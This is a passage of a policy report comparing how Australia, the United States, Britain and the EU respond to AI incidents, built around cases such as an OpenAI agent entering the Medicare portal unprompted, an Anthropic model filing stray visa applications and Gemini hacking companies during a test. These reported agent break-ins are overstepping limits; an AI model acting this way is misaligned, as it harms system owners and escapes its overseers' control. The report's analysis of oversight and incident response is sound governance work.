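Kwon repeated the apology in person before the joint select committee in Sydney on 6 October. Pearlman (2026) noted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman did not attend. The committee's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and that the company's response "was not good enough".

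In his evidence, he said OpenAI would change how it reports in two ways. It would tell affected parties sooner, even with partial information, and it would use "all the right channels" so that several parts of government heard. The first change directly addresses the 29 days. The second is harder for a company to carry out alone, because Australia had no single place for a developer to report an AI incident. But OpenAI could have used a better channel than a public tip-off inbox, since its chief executive was meeting a senior minister that same month.

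White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company had also strengthened its security protocols. Kwon said that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to improving alignment (making models act as people intend) had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage". OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. These figures show that the company was making a serious effort by October, but they give little indication of whether the next notice will be faster.

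Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites from AI agents like the OpenAI one that had entered the portal. He said OpenAI had found no events involving Australian websites beyond those already public.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that the company had looked for unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems and found none. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related incidents, which the government was considering.

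PM&C later judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate but described its cooperation since then as constructive. At the hearing, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's voluntary email.

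## What did the official review of that incident conclude?

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review, which concluded that the government's processes suited malicious cyber activity but did not help officials recognise an AI incident of this kind. It also concluded that the technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator needed to share information faster. The government released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November 2026 and accepted them all, although several are only that officials consider a change.

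### Terms of reference and participants

PM&C's *Terms of Reference* came out on 24 September, the day Albanese announced the breach. The department had to decide whether Australia's laws, governance and information-sharing arrangements were fit for "a cyber incident involving AI". It was to make recommendations in five areas:

- reporting requirements, including thresholds and pathways
- roles, escalation pathways and information sharing within the federal government
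- what AI firms must tell the government during an incident, and how they must cooperate
- whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement deter such incidents
- the protection of government networks against AI vulnerabilities

These terms treated the event as a cyber incident, although officials had struggled in September with how to classify it. The label was reasonable, because a model had entered a computer system, but it directed the review away from AI failures with no cyber element, such as a model that gives clinics incomplete patient summaries. PM&C partly corrected for this by also considering how prepared the government was for AI risks in general.

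Under the terms of reference, PM&C worked with the Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The Prime Minister's media release in November added the Office of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Neither list includes the National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA), which leads by default on unlisted hazards.

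PM&C's review sets out what happened and what the government did, then uses the incident as a case study to examine AI developers' obligations, the government's incident management and its cyber defences. About nine pages deal with developers and about six with incident management.

The recommendations appeared 47 days after the terms of reference, which is quick for a review involving this many agencies. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reported that the government had released only the recommendations, although The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister had unveiled the review's "findings". The public could not read the findings until PM&C published the full text, some time between 10 November and early December.

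### Why officials did not see what was new

PM&C judged the existing processes "well designed and tested" for malicious cyber activity. In those cases, responders look for an attacker, work out what the attacker accessed, fix the vulnerability and escalate if the damage is serious.

The Medicare incident had few features that would normally cause alarm. The intruder was a company's own model on a research task, the company had reported it voluntarily, and the data were only statistics. Someone assessing the damage would have seen what looked like a small problem that was nearly over.

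The incident mattered mainly because an AI agent had broken in without anyone telling it to. PM&C found that officials were unsure whether the incident was novel and, if so, how novel. Technical staff can handle a routine incident alone, but a new kind of incident requires officials to ask whether the law covers it, what to demand from the developer and whether to warn other governments. Because officials had not settled whether this incident was novel, the government as a whole did not consider its policy, regulatory and strategic implications early.

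This was mostly a failure to recognize the incident, since the cyber plan already covered it and the Coordinator could have led the response from the first day. But the plan's triage factors all concern impact, so an analyst had no particular reason to call the Coordinator just because the intruder was an AI agent.

The timeline that Information Age drew from the tabled messages supports the finding that information moved too slowly, but uncertainty about novelty can explain at most part of the nine days before the Coordinator heard. It cannot explain the first 35 and a half hours, because nobody at Services Australia had read the email yet. It fits best with the four days after 15 September, when ASD knew about the incident and the Coordinator did not.

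PM&C's praise for the ordinary cyber processes may also be too generous. According to OpenAI's email, the model could run commands on the server through the portal's public side without logging in. Security teams usually treat a flaw like that as urgent, whoever reports it, because anyone else who finds it may be able to do the same. Yet Services Australia didn't confirm the flaw until the fifth day after the email arrived. Part of the delay therefore looks like slow handling of an ordinary vulnerability report, which better recognition of AI incidents would not have fixed.

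### Escalation and information sharing

PM&C wants the technical agencies, the "enabling agencies" and the Coordinator to share more information with each other. This is meant to start coordination with others quickly, so that decision makers can respond to incidents with "significant public interest implications".

Public interest is probably a better test than technical damage for incidents like this. A company's AI agent does little damage by reading harmless statistics, but people have good reason to want to know that it has broken into a government website. If staff had applied the public interest test when they opened the email on Friday 11 September, they would probably have called the Coordinator that afternoon.

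The reference to enabling agencies is also useful because it would probably include the AI Safety Institute. In September, the institute heard about the incident as late as the Coordinator did, although its staff were among the few people in government with the expertise to judge whether the model's behaviour was unusual.

The executive summary states firmly that the agencies "should" strengthen information sharing, but it sets no time limit and does not name an official to make the call. A rule that ASD must tell the Coordinator within 24 hours about any incident involving an AI agent would be much easier to check than a general promise to share more, which agencies could believe they were keeping while disagreeing about which incidents warranted a call. The agencies could adopt a firm rule without new legislation because their own operational protocols already govern these briefings.

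### Crisis plans for other hazards

PM&C expects AI to change the likelihood, severity and consequences of many kinds of hazard. It therefore wants the agencies that lead responses to these hazards to reassess their risks, coordination and plans.

According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the recommendation is that agencies responsible for national crisis plans should "consider" how AI could affect the hazards in those plans, then report their findings and proposed changes by the end of 2026. The deadline makes this more demanding than most recommendations to consider something, because each agency has to report its findings. The health department, for example, might ask whether AI makes a deliberately engineered outbreak more likely, and whether its pandemic plan still works if many patients take medical advice from chatbots.

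This approach treats AI as something that can make any listed hazard worse. The Strategist has called for AI to be listed as a hazard with its own lead department, which this approach does not do by itself.

Assigning the work to agencies with existing plans could also leave out an AI failure unlike any listed hazard, because no national plan covers the "novel or ambiguous hazard" entry. PM&C or NEMA could take on that work, since they choose the lead in such cases.

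Agencies also had only 51 days between the release of the recommendations and the year-end deadline, and many of them probably have few AI specialists. They might ask the AI Safety Institute for help, but another recommendation is for the institute to consider what capacity it needs for its own research and testing.

### "Consider" or "do"?

The recommendations and the summary's conclusion on information sharing vary a good deal in what they require:

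| Subject | Who has to act | What the wording requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information during an incident | Technical agencies, enabling agencies and the Coordinator | Do: strengthen it |
| Crisis plans | Agencies responsible for national plans | Consider AI's effects, then report by the end of 2026 |
| AI Safety Institute's capacity | The institute | Consider what it needs |
| Contact with frontier developers | Australian Government | Do: strengthen it and engage with OpenAI's Australian taskforce; explore staff exchanges |
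| AI research and training in Australia | Australian Government | Do: continue to encourage it |
| Reporting by developers | Australian Government | Consider making it mandatory; explore legal protection for those who report |
| Criminal law | Attorney-General's Department, consulting the police, Home Affairs and others | Consider options for reform |

By accepting the recommendations on reporting and criminal law, the government agreed only to consider changes, so it could carry them out in full and still leave the law as it is. Separately from the review, it has said that it plans to legislate in 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026), implementation had begun by 20 November, but officials were still working out how to carry out the recommendations and expected more consultation before anyone drafted legislation.

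Agencies can improve information sharing inside government without waiting for that legislation, so whether they do is a fair early test of how seriously they are taking the review.

Other recommendations concern defence. EconoTimes lists AI training for agency staff, stronger basic protections and fewer government systems reachable from the internet. PM&C also wants agencies to use more AI in their own defences and to study how autonomous agents might choose different targets from human attackers. That may matter because the agent in the Medicare case broke into a statistics website that few criminals would bother with. It did so because it had to find out how much the government spends on skin medicines.

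### How far one minor incident can take a review

Albanese described the privacy harm as "minor", but added that other areas could have "more serious implications". The low level of harm probably helps explain the slow escalation. If an agent had stopped Medicare payments, ministers would likely have heard within hours, even if nobody understood what was new about the incident. The review is therefore better evidence of how the government handles early warnings than of how it would handle an emergency. In an emergency, the harder problems might be different, such as who can order a developer to shut a model down. This incident could not test those problems because the model had already finished its task.

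PM&C expects more incidents and cites comparable ones outside Australia that OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed. Those disclosures support its expectation, but they contain little about how Australian agencies would cope.

The reviewers were also close to the events. PM&C maintains the crisis framework, so it was partly reviewing its own work. Each of the four bodies in the terms of reference had a role in September's response or should have had one. Their interests differed somewhat. Services Australia and ASD knew about the incident first, while the Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard late and had good reason to press for better information sharing. But all four could comfortably accept novelty as the main explanation, because it places the fault in the process rather than in any one agency.

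There is no evidence that this shaped the findings, and outside reviewers might well have needed much longer than 47 days. Still, a later examination by the Cyber Incident Review Board would be more independent of the agencies under review. It could also look more closely at the five days between the email's arrival and the call to ASD, which PM&C's emphasis on novelty explains least.

### Criticism from parliament and researchers

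Parliament's joint select committee on AI gave separate advice before the review was finished. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the bipartisan committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted the government to immediately review the protections on its data repositories.

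PM&C later recommended exploring secondments and technical placements with developers, mainly to exchange information. The committee had asked for more. Its experts would have to report problems, which a company might not welcome from a visiting public servant.

PM&C and the committee also differ on AI training in Australia. PM&C wants the government to encourage frontier developers to work there because that would give Australia more leverage over them. The committee would use that leverage from the start, by letting companies train models in Australia only if security agencies got early access to the models. This could produce better warnings, but it might also lead some companies to train elsewhere.

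Outside commentary in November focused on the companies as well. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report in which the AI researcher Toby Walsh said that the people who run AI companies should face criminal liability because fines were too small to deter them. On 20 November, EconoTimes quoted Michael Duffy, an associate professor at Monash University, as saying that the potential harm from AI "could be quite significant". Neither comment dealt with the nine days the warning took to reach the Coordinator, and both appeared before Gallagher tabled the messages that document the delay.

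The committee also proposed a continuing parliamentary inquiry to monitor AI. If parliament sets one up, its members could ask in 2027 which agencies met the year-end deadline for their crisis plans and how soon ASD now calls the Coordinator.

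## How does the United States divide the work?

The United States divides the response to a cyber incident by function, with a different agency leading each part and no single department leading the whole. In October and November 2026, the Trump administration added bodies and procedures for AI to this model. These give developers more places to send a warning, but they do not establish who would lead the response to an AI incident, and very few of their provisions for developers are binding.

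### The older cyber model

The model comes from Presidential Policy Directive 41, a presidential order on how federal agencies coordinate during cyber incidents. A national plan puts the order into practice. The first version dates from 2016, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, is responsible for updating it. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft that the agency released for public comment that December, sets out four "lines of effort":

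| Line of effort | What it involves | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Asset response | Helping the victim protect its systems | CISA |
| Threat response | Investigating the crime and pursuing whoever is responsible | The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI |
| Intelligence support | Bringing together what the government knows about the threat | The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center |
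| Affected entity response | The victim's own work to manage the incident | The victim |

A federal agency that suffers an incident leads and pays for its own response, in coordination with CISA. A private company mostly handles its own response, although officials follow its progress. If an AI agent entered an American equivalent of the Medicare portal, the agency that ran the portal would lead, CISA would help with repairs, and the FBI would try to find who was responsible. Military and intelligence networks have separate arrangements.

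Two committees connect these efforts. The Cyber Response Group, run from the president's executive office, handles policy and can send options to the deputy heads of the main security departments. For a significant incident, the agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to agree on objectives and allocate resources. That group does much of what Australia's National Cyber Security Coordinator does, but it is formed for a single incident, whereas the Coordinator is a permanent official whom people can call before an incident.

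An incident counts as significant if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Because the list includes public confidence, an AI agent's break-in to a government website could qualify even if the agent read only harmless statistics and the repair took an afternoon. But someone would have to argue this early, and demonstrable harm to public confidence is hard to show before the public has heard about the incident.

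The plan covers only the cyber part of an incident. If a cyber incident also damages equipment or threatens public health, other emergency arrangements deal with those effects. Companies, states and cities can choose whether to follow the plan.

CISA labelled the 2024 draft "pre-decisional", and it is unclear whether the agency ever finalised it. This makes little difference to who leads, because the presidential directive sets out the four lines. But some of the draft's details, such as CISA's possible role as secretariat for the coordination group, may never have become policy. The draft's information also dates from October 2024, well before the incidents that led officials to make separate arrangements for AI.

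### The visa applications and the police tip

The older model is a poor fit for Anthropic's 20 stray visa applications and for the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

The State Department would lead on the visa applications as the affected agency. But CISA would have no weakness to repair, the FBI no obvious criminal to find, and the intelligence agencies no foreign attacker to identify. The department mainly needed to know why the model had left its practice environment and whether it would do so again. Only Anthropic could answer that, and none of the four lines of effort covers getting answers from a developer.

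The police tip was probably not a cyber incident, because it did not threaten a computer or its data. A city police force received it, and the federal plan gives city police little guidance on whom to call about a misbehaving AI model.

Hoefer recounts that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened, which may also be true of the Medicare case. A rule requiring developers to report promptly would have shortened only the time after Anthropic knew, so better monitoring inside the company would have helped more.

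Neither incident did much damage, and more serious ones occurred in 2026. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Other developers also disclosed incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

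Still, Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the visa applications prompted the first "action" by the White House's new AI task force. The task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. Perhaps the administration found it harder to leave an incident to the companies when it happened on a federal department's own website.

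### The Super Intelligence Force

The task force is called the Super Intelligence Force. Researchers usually reserve "super intelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the administration also applies the term to models that companies are already testing and selling. The Force therefore covers current incidents as well as future ones.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor. President Trump named all four, but the Force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It cannot order CISA or the FBI to do anything that its members could not already order through their own offices.

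The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that this began a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI, which would end around 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
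- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

The last area is the closest to the visa and police incidents. In *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, Wasinger and Yang (2026) say that the Force's remit reportedly includes how companies report AI incidents and how Washington should respond to them. The government could therefore decide by February who leads the response. But in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) cites a White House account that the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

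The choice of chair connects the Force to the older arrangement for cyber incidents, because Clayton's office already leads intelligence support in those. That helps if a foreign government has stolen or misused a model. The benefit is less clear when an American company's model has done something nobody asked for, because the company holds most of the evidence. CISA's experience would be at least as relevant in that case, but none of the Force's four leaders runs CISA.

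The leaders have tried to make up for their lack of formal power with warnings. They told companies that late notification and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but did not specify a penalty. Michael has been more specific, promising to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. A company that sells its models around the world would have to take that seriously. But export controls are poorly suited to punishing a company for sending a report three weeks late, and the threat may not change much because officials are unlikely to carry it out.

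### Emil Michael's reporting process

At the October meeting, the Force assigned Michael to design a way for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules) and other problems. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took on a separate working group for the White House accord, a set of safety pledges that AI chief executives had signed in September.

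Michael updated the Force on 12 November about national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in the Express Tribune. The members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure providers to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

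Accounts differ on who would get legal relief. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, claims that the Force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. Reuters mentions protection only for infrastructure providers, and its account is probably more reliable, since Emergent gives the wrong date for the meeting. If Reuters is right, a hospital or power company might be able to report an AI attack with less legal risk, but the developer whose model carried it out would get no protection.

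An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, was also due to expire in December. It gives legal protection to companies that monitor their networks for threats and share what they find. Michael's process would be harder to launch without it, at least for incidents that involve a cyberattack.

By early December there was still no public sign of a working process. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta wrote that companies were deciding for themselves how, when and what to report. The Force met the accord's six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) on 3 December, and the White House then published the companies' deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them: by 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.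 Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

None of these deadlines concerns reporting incidents to the government, although Michael had received that job seven weeks earlier. Some of the commitments may help indirectly. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A company that watches for this should find its incidents sooner, which would have made the biggest difference in the Philadelphia case. But the government would still depend on companies to report what they find, and it has not yet told them whom to contact.

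### The joint practices for developers

The day after the Force's first meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which covers some of the same topics. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents with little human supervision. The guidance is also the source of the term "control incident".

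Much of the advice is about preventing such incidents. Developers should give an agent access only to what it needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and build a way to stop it quickly. They should also assume agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the systems around them. An approved list might have stopped the visa applications by letting the model reach the practice form but not the live website.

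After an incident, a developer should preserve the evidence, work out what the agent did and strengthen the controls before letting it resume. The developer should also coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

Telling a victim is different from telling the government, even when the victim is a government agency, so it is sensible to list the two separately. OpenAI's email to Services Australia reached the owner of the website, but the news took nine days to reach the officials who coordinate a national response. Under the American guidance, a developer in OpenAI's position should contact the affected agency and also notify the government through a separate channel. Hoefer describes channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA for reporting near misses as well as incidents.

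Under the guidance, developers are supposed to set criteria for scoring the severity of an incident, but the three agencies list severity scores as future work. Until there is a common scale, two companies could grade the same event differently, and one might report it while the other did not.

### The Justice Department's task force

In early November the Justice Department set up its own AI task force. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force.

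On 3 December the Justice Department issued nine pages of guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies that use AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the guidance creates no new legal obligations and that the department does not intend to be a "general regulator" of AI. Prosecutors will look at whether people in the company took part in wrongdoing or deliberately ignored it. Unplanned behaviour by a model does not by itself make a company criminally liable.

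A developer whose model unexpectedly entered somebody else's server would therefore probably not face charges for the first incident. Its position would be weaker if this kept happening and managers did nothing, because they could no longer claim it was unexpected. Under the guidance, telling a system to "follow the law" is also not enough to show that a compliance programme works.

Companies have a reason to report their own incidents, since prosecutors can treat early detection and self-reporting as evidence that a programme was effective. But prosecutors decide whether to give that credit, so it offers a company less certainty than a rule about what the government may do with the report. The task force's link to the Super Intelligence Force could make lawyers even more cautious. If a warning sent to Michael's office might reach prosecutors, a company may want its lawyers to review every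 sentence first, which would slow a system meant to give early warning.

### What is binding

Fischer and Presta conclude that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents. The main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who it is for | Is it binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Incident Response Plan | Federal agencies, and others that choose to follow it | No |
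| The Force's instruction to report rogue behaviour | AI companies | No statute gives the Force authority to enforce it |
| White House accord | The six signatories | No, although Trump has called it "morally binding" |
| Joint practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA | Organisations that train or test AI agents | No |
| Justice Department guidance | Companies that use AI | It adds no duties, but existing criminal law still applies |
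| State reporting laws | Large frontier developers | Yes, for a narrow set of serious incidents |

None of the agent breakouts up to the end of November clearly met the threshold in the state laws, according to Fischer and Presta. A company could therefore still legally keep quiet about most of the incidents that led to the activity in Washington.

The administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to lead to disputes over who pays. Victims might also lose these lawsuits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts think American law may not cover agents that act on their own. The main federal computer crime law, for example, requires proof that someone intentionally entered a system without permission. Even a strong liability system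 would help mostly after an incident, and only if the victim knew whose model was responsible.

### Where two bodies have the same job

The clearest overlap is in receiving a developer's warning. Michael's process is supposed to receive such warnings, and the joint practices already offer channels to three agencies. The FBI would also expect to hear about a computer intrusion. A further group exists to share information about software weaknesses. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) described it in July as a formal link between AI developers and providers of essential services. Because the NSA is part of the Defence Department, two offices in that department could receive separate reports of one incident.

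Hoefer argues that the Force and the three agencies have different scopes. The Force covers all kinds of incidents with advanced models, while the joint practices concentrate on models that cross a limit on their own. This division is reasonable for policy work but hard to use in the first hours of an incident, when a developer may have to choose a channel before it knows whether a user tricked the model or the model acted without instructions.

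NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from May, separates the continuing exchange of safety information, which can involve many organisations, from incident reporting, which means formally notifying a designated government body. Several agencies can usefully take part in the exchange, but a developer with an urgent report needs one office that must respond and then tell the others.

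It is also unclear who coordinates above the agencies. The Cyber Response Group already handles policy for significant cyber incidents, while the Force is developing policy for AI. If an AI agent disrupted a power company, both would have a claim to advise the president, and it is uncertain which would call the first meeting. The Force may not exist in its present form after its 120 days, so the Cyber Response Group is probably the safer choice for an emergency in the near future.

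The technical experts may have a similar problem with their chain of command. NIST's part of the joint practices came from the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department body that does much of the work of an AI safety institute. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Reporting directly to the White House could get an expert warning to senior officials quickly. But if the arrangement remains informal, the Commerce Department may not know what its experts have advised, and other agencies may not know whether that advice is a technical judgement or the White House's position.

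## How do Britain, the European Union, China and Japan divide it?

Britain is clearer than the United States about who takes charge when nobody is sure who should. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, coordinates the response until a lead department is in place. The European Union splits the work among 27 national governments and across two separate sets of EU law. China has put AI security in its national emergency plan, and Japan's AI safety institute has proposed in detail how to respond to AI incidents without specifying who would lead.

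### Britain's lead department model

Each kind of emergency in Britain has a lead government department, usually the one that already handles that area of policy and has the expertise. If banks stopped working, for example, the Treasury would lead. The lead department coordinates the others, informs the public, briefs ministers and answers to Parliament. The lead can change as the work changes. In a serious flood, the environment department leads the response and the local government department leads the recovery.

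Under *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's crisis manual, local services deal with most emergencies. A lead department steps in when an emergency needs national coordination. The most serious cases go to COBR, the Cabinet Office's system of crisis meetings and staff.

The British government's published list of emergency leads, *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023), covers 46 types of emergency but has no entry for AI. The government left out a few risks on national security grounds, so an unpublished AI entry could exist.

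The missing entry probably matters less in Britain than in Australia, because thirteen of the British entries cover disruption to a service, such as health care or electricity, whatever the cause. If a widely used model started leaving drug allergies out of patient summaries in English hospitals, the health department would lead, and officials would not first have to decide whether this was a cyber incident.

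Classifying incidents by their effects works less well when an incident has hardly any. An AI agent that reads harmless statistics on a government website doesn't disrupt anything, so none of the 13 entries clearly applies. Even if it did cause disruption, the entry for government services has no single lead department, though the Cabinet Office is expected to support the response.

Under *The Amber Book*, if it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister's Office on the choice and coordinates the response itself in the meantime, "leading where necessary". Civil Service World's *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office* reports that the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, acts as the senior official in charge if it is unclear who that should be.

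In Australia, PM&C chooses the lead agency, and NEMA leads until then. The British arrangement has one fewer handover, and the body temporarily in charge has direct access to the prime minister. But it has the same weakness as Australia's, because the Cabinet Office cannot step in if the officials who know about an incident think it too small to report.

### Attacks and failures go to different bodies

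The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is Britain's main technical responder and coordinates the response to most nationally significant cyber incidents. According to the NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents*, in the most serious category ministers and the Cabinet Office provide strategic leadership through COBR, while the NCSC continues to coordinate the technical response.

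The NCSC therefore has a larger role than its Australian counterpart, ASD, which shares responsibility for major incidents with a separate National Cyber Security Coordinator. The British arrangement removes the need for one of the calls that came late in the Medicare case. But it also means that technical specialists are the first to judge an incident's wider importance, and the Australian response went wrong at that step.

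Britain also has a body for incidents inside government, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC jointly sponsors. According to the *Government Cyber Action Plan*, which the technology department (DSIT) published in January 2026, each department manages its own incidents, and the centre helps if an incident spreads or is too much for one department. If a Medicare-style break-in happened in Britain, the agency that ran the website would start the response, and the centre would be the natural place to call for help.

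The January plan has a separate arrangement for "resilience incidents", in which systems fail without an attack. DSIT itself was to coordinate the nationally significant ones. Its example was the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty software update disrupted thousands of British services, cost the economy between £1.7 billion and £2.3 billion, and required a response from across government.

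A faulty update to a popular AI model could cause very similar trouble, so having a coordinator for failures is an advantage over a plan written only for cyber incidents. Control incidents are harder to assign. If an agent breaks into a server without being told to, the victim sees an attack and the developer sees a malfunction. The NCSC would probably take the case because there was an intrusion.

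DSIT also planned to extend the coordination centre's remit to failures that affect several parts of government, in a phase of work due to finish by March 2027. That would help with control incidents on government systems, because the same team would handle an incident regardless of how officials classified it.

The UK government's *Government Cyber Incident Response Plan (G-CIRP)*, a document of about 50 pages, sets out the full division of roles. The division is hard to check from outside because people can read the plan only after signing in to a government website.

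### What happened when Britain abolished its technology department

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and divided up its work, which left the January plan partly out of date. The plan had made DSIT's top civil servant responsible for cyber risks that cross departments, including the risks of adopting generative AI widely. DSIT also housed the Government Cyber Unit, which contains the coordination centre.

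It is unclear who inherited these roles. The UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*, does not mention the Government Cyber Unit. The Government Digital Service moved to the culture department, and the unit may have gone with it, since the service was responsible for the public sector's cyber security under changes that Starmer (2025), then prime minister, announced in *Machinery of Government*. Two weeks after the abolition, a parliamentary committee had still not seen a detailed statement of what it meant, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*.

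This confusion is most likely to arise when an AI model fails. The culture department now has telecoms and the digital service, while the centre of government has AI policy. Either could reasonably claim to have inherited DSIT's job of coordinating the response to major failures. The Cabinet Office could choose between them under its rule for cases where the lead department is unclear, but it would be better to do so before an incident.

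Britain's AI safety institute, the AI Security Institute, is now in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, along with an AI Taskforce, according to the UK government's July press release *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The office combines the prime minister's staff with core parts of the Cabinet Office, so the government's AI specialists are close to the officials who would take charge of an incident with no obvious lead. Australia's institute, by contrast, is in the industry department.

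The institute can reach the prime minister quickly. In a transcript published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham read to MPs from a letter the institute had sent the day before, which warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The letter was about a general risk, though, and an urgent report about one incident might take a different route.

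The institute is a research organisation, and the July announcements did not give it a role in emergencies. Earlier in the year, an MP asked how the government coordinated its preparations for losing control of an AI system. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the minister pointed to the institute's research.

Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI on 30 November and will chair it himself. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives its purpose as to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". The announcement gave the committee no role in responding to incidents, so urgent decisions are still made in COBR. The committee could still help by deciding who takes over DSIT's duties.

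### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

A cyberattack tested part of this system on Thursday 26 November, when it hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits to millions of people. Martin (2026) reported in *British government takes services offline following ‘cyber incident’* that the department took some online services down as a precaution and said the next day that regular payments were not affected. The department was working with the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre.

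The January plan had assigned the work to these bodies, so the abolition of DSIT had evidently not stopped the centre from operating. The department also told the public within about a day, though it had little choice, since people would have noticed that the services were missing.

The AI side of the response is less clear. Burnham told MPs on the Monday that the attack was "AI-enabled", while Downing Street said only that its speed and nature suggested it was. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, noted that Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack on its own. The difference matters because the cyber arrangements fit an attack by a person much better than a control incident.

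Burnham ordered an investigation into the cause and asked for two reviews, one of the lessons and one of every department's cyber defences. The government planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. That plan would be an obvious place to state who now coordinates the response to a failure that is not an attack.

### The European Union

The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU cannot take charge of an emergency as a national government can. French officials, for example, would lead the response to an incident in France. The EU mainly contributes rules that every member must follow and networks through which member states help each other.

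The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires each member country to have at least one authority for managing cyber crises and at least one computer security incident response team (CSIRT) for technical work. A country with several crisis authorities must choose in advance which one will coordinate the response to large cyber incidents.

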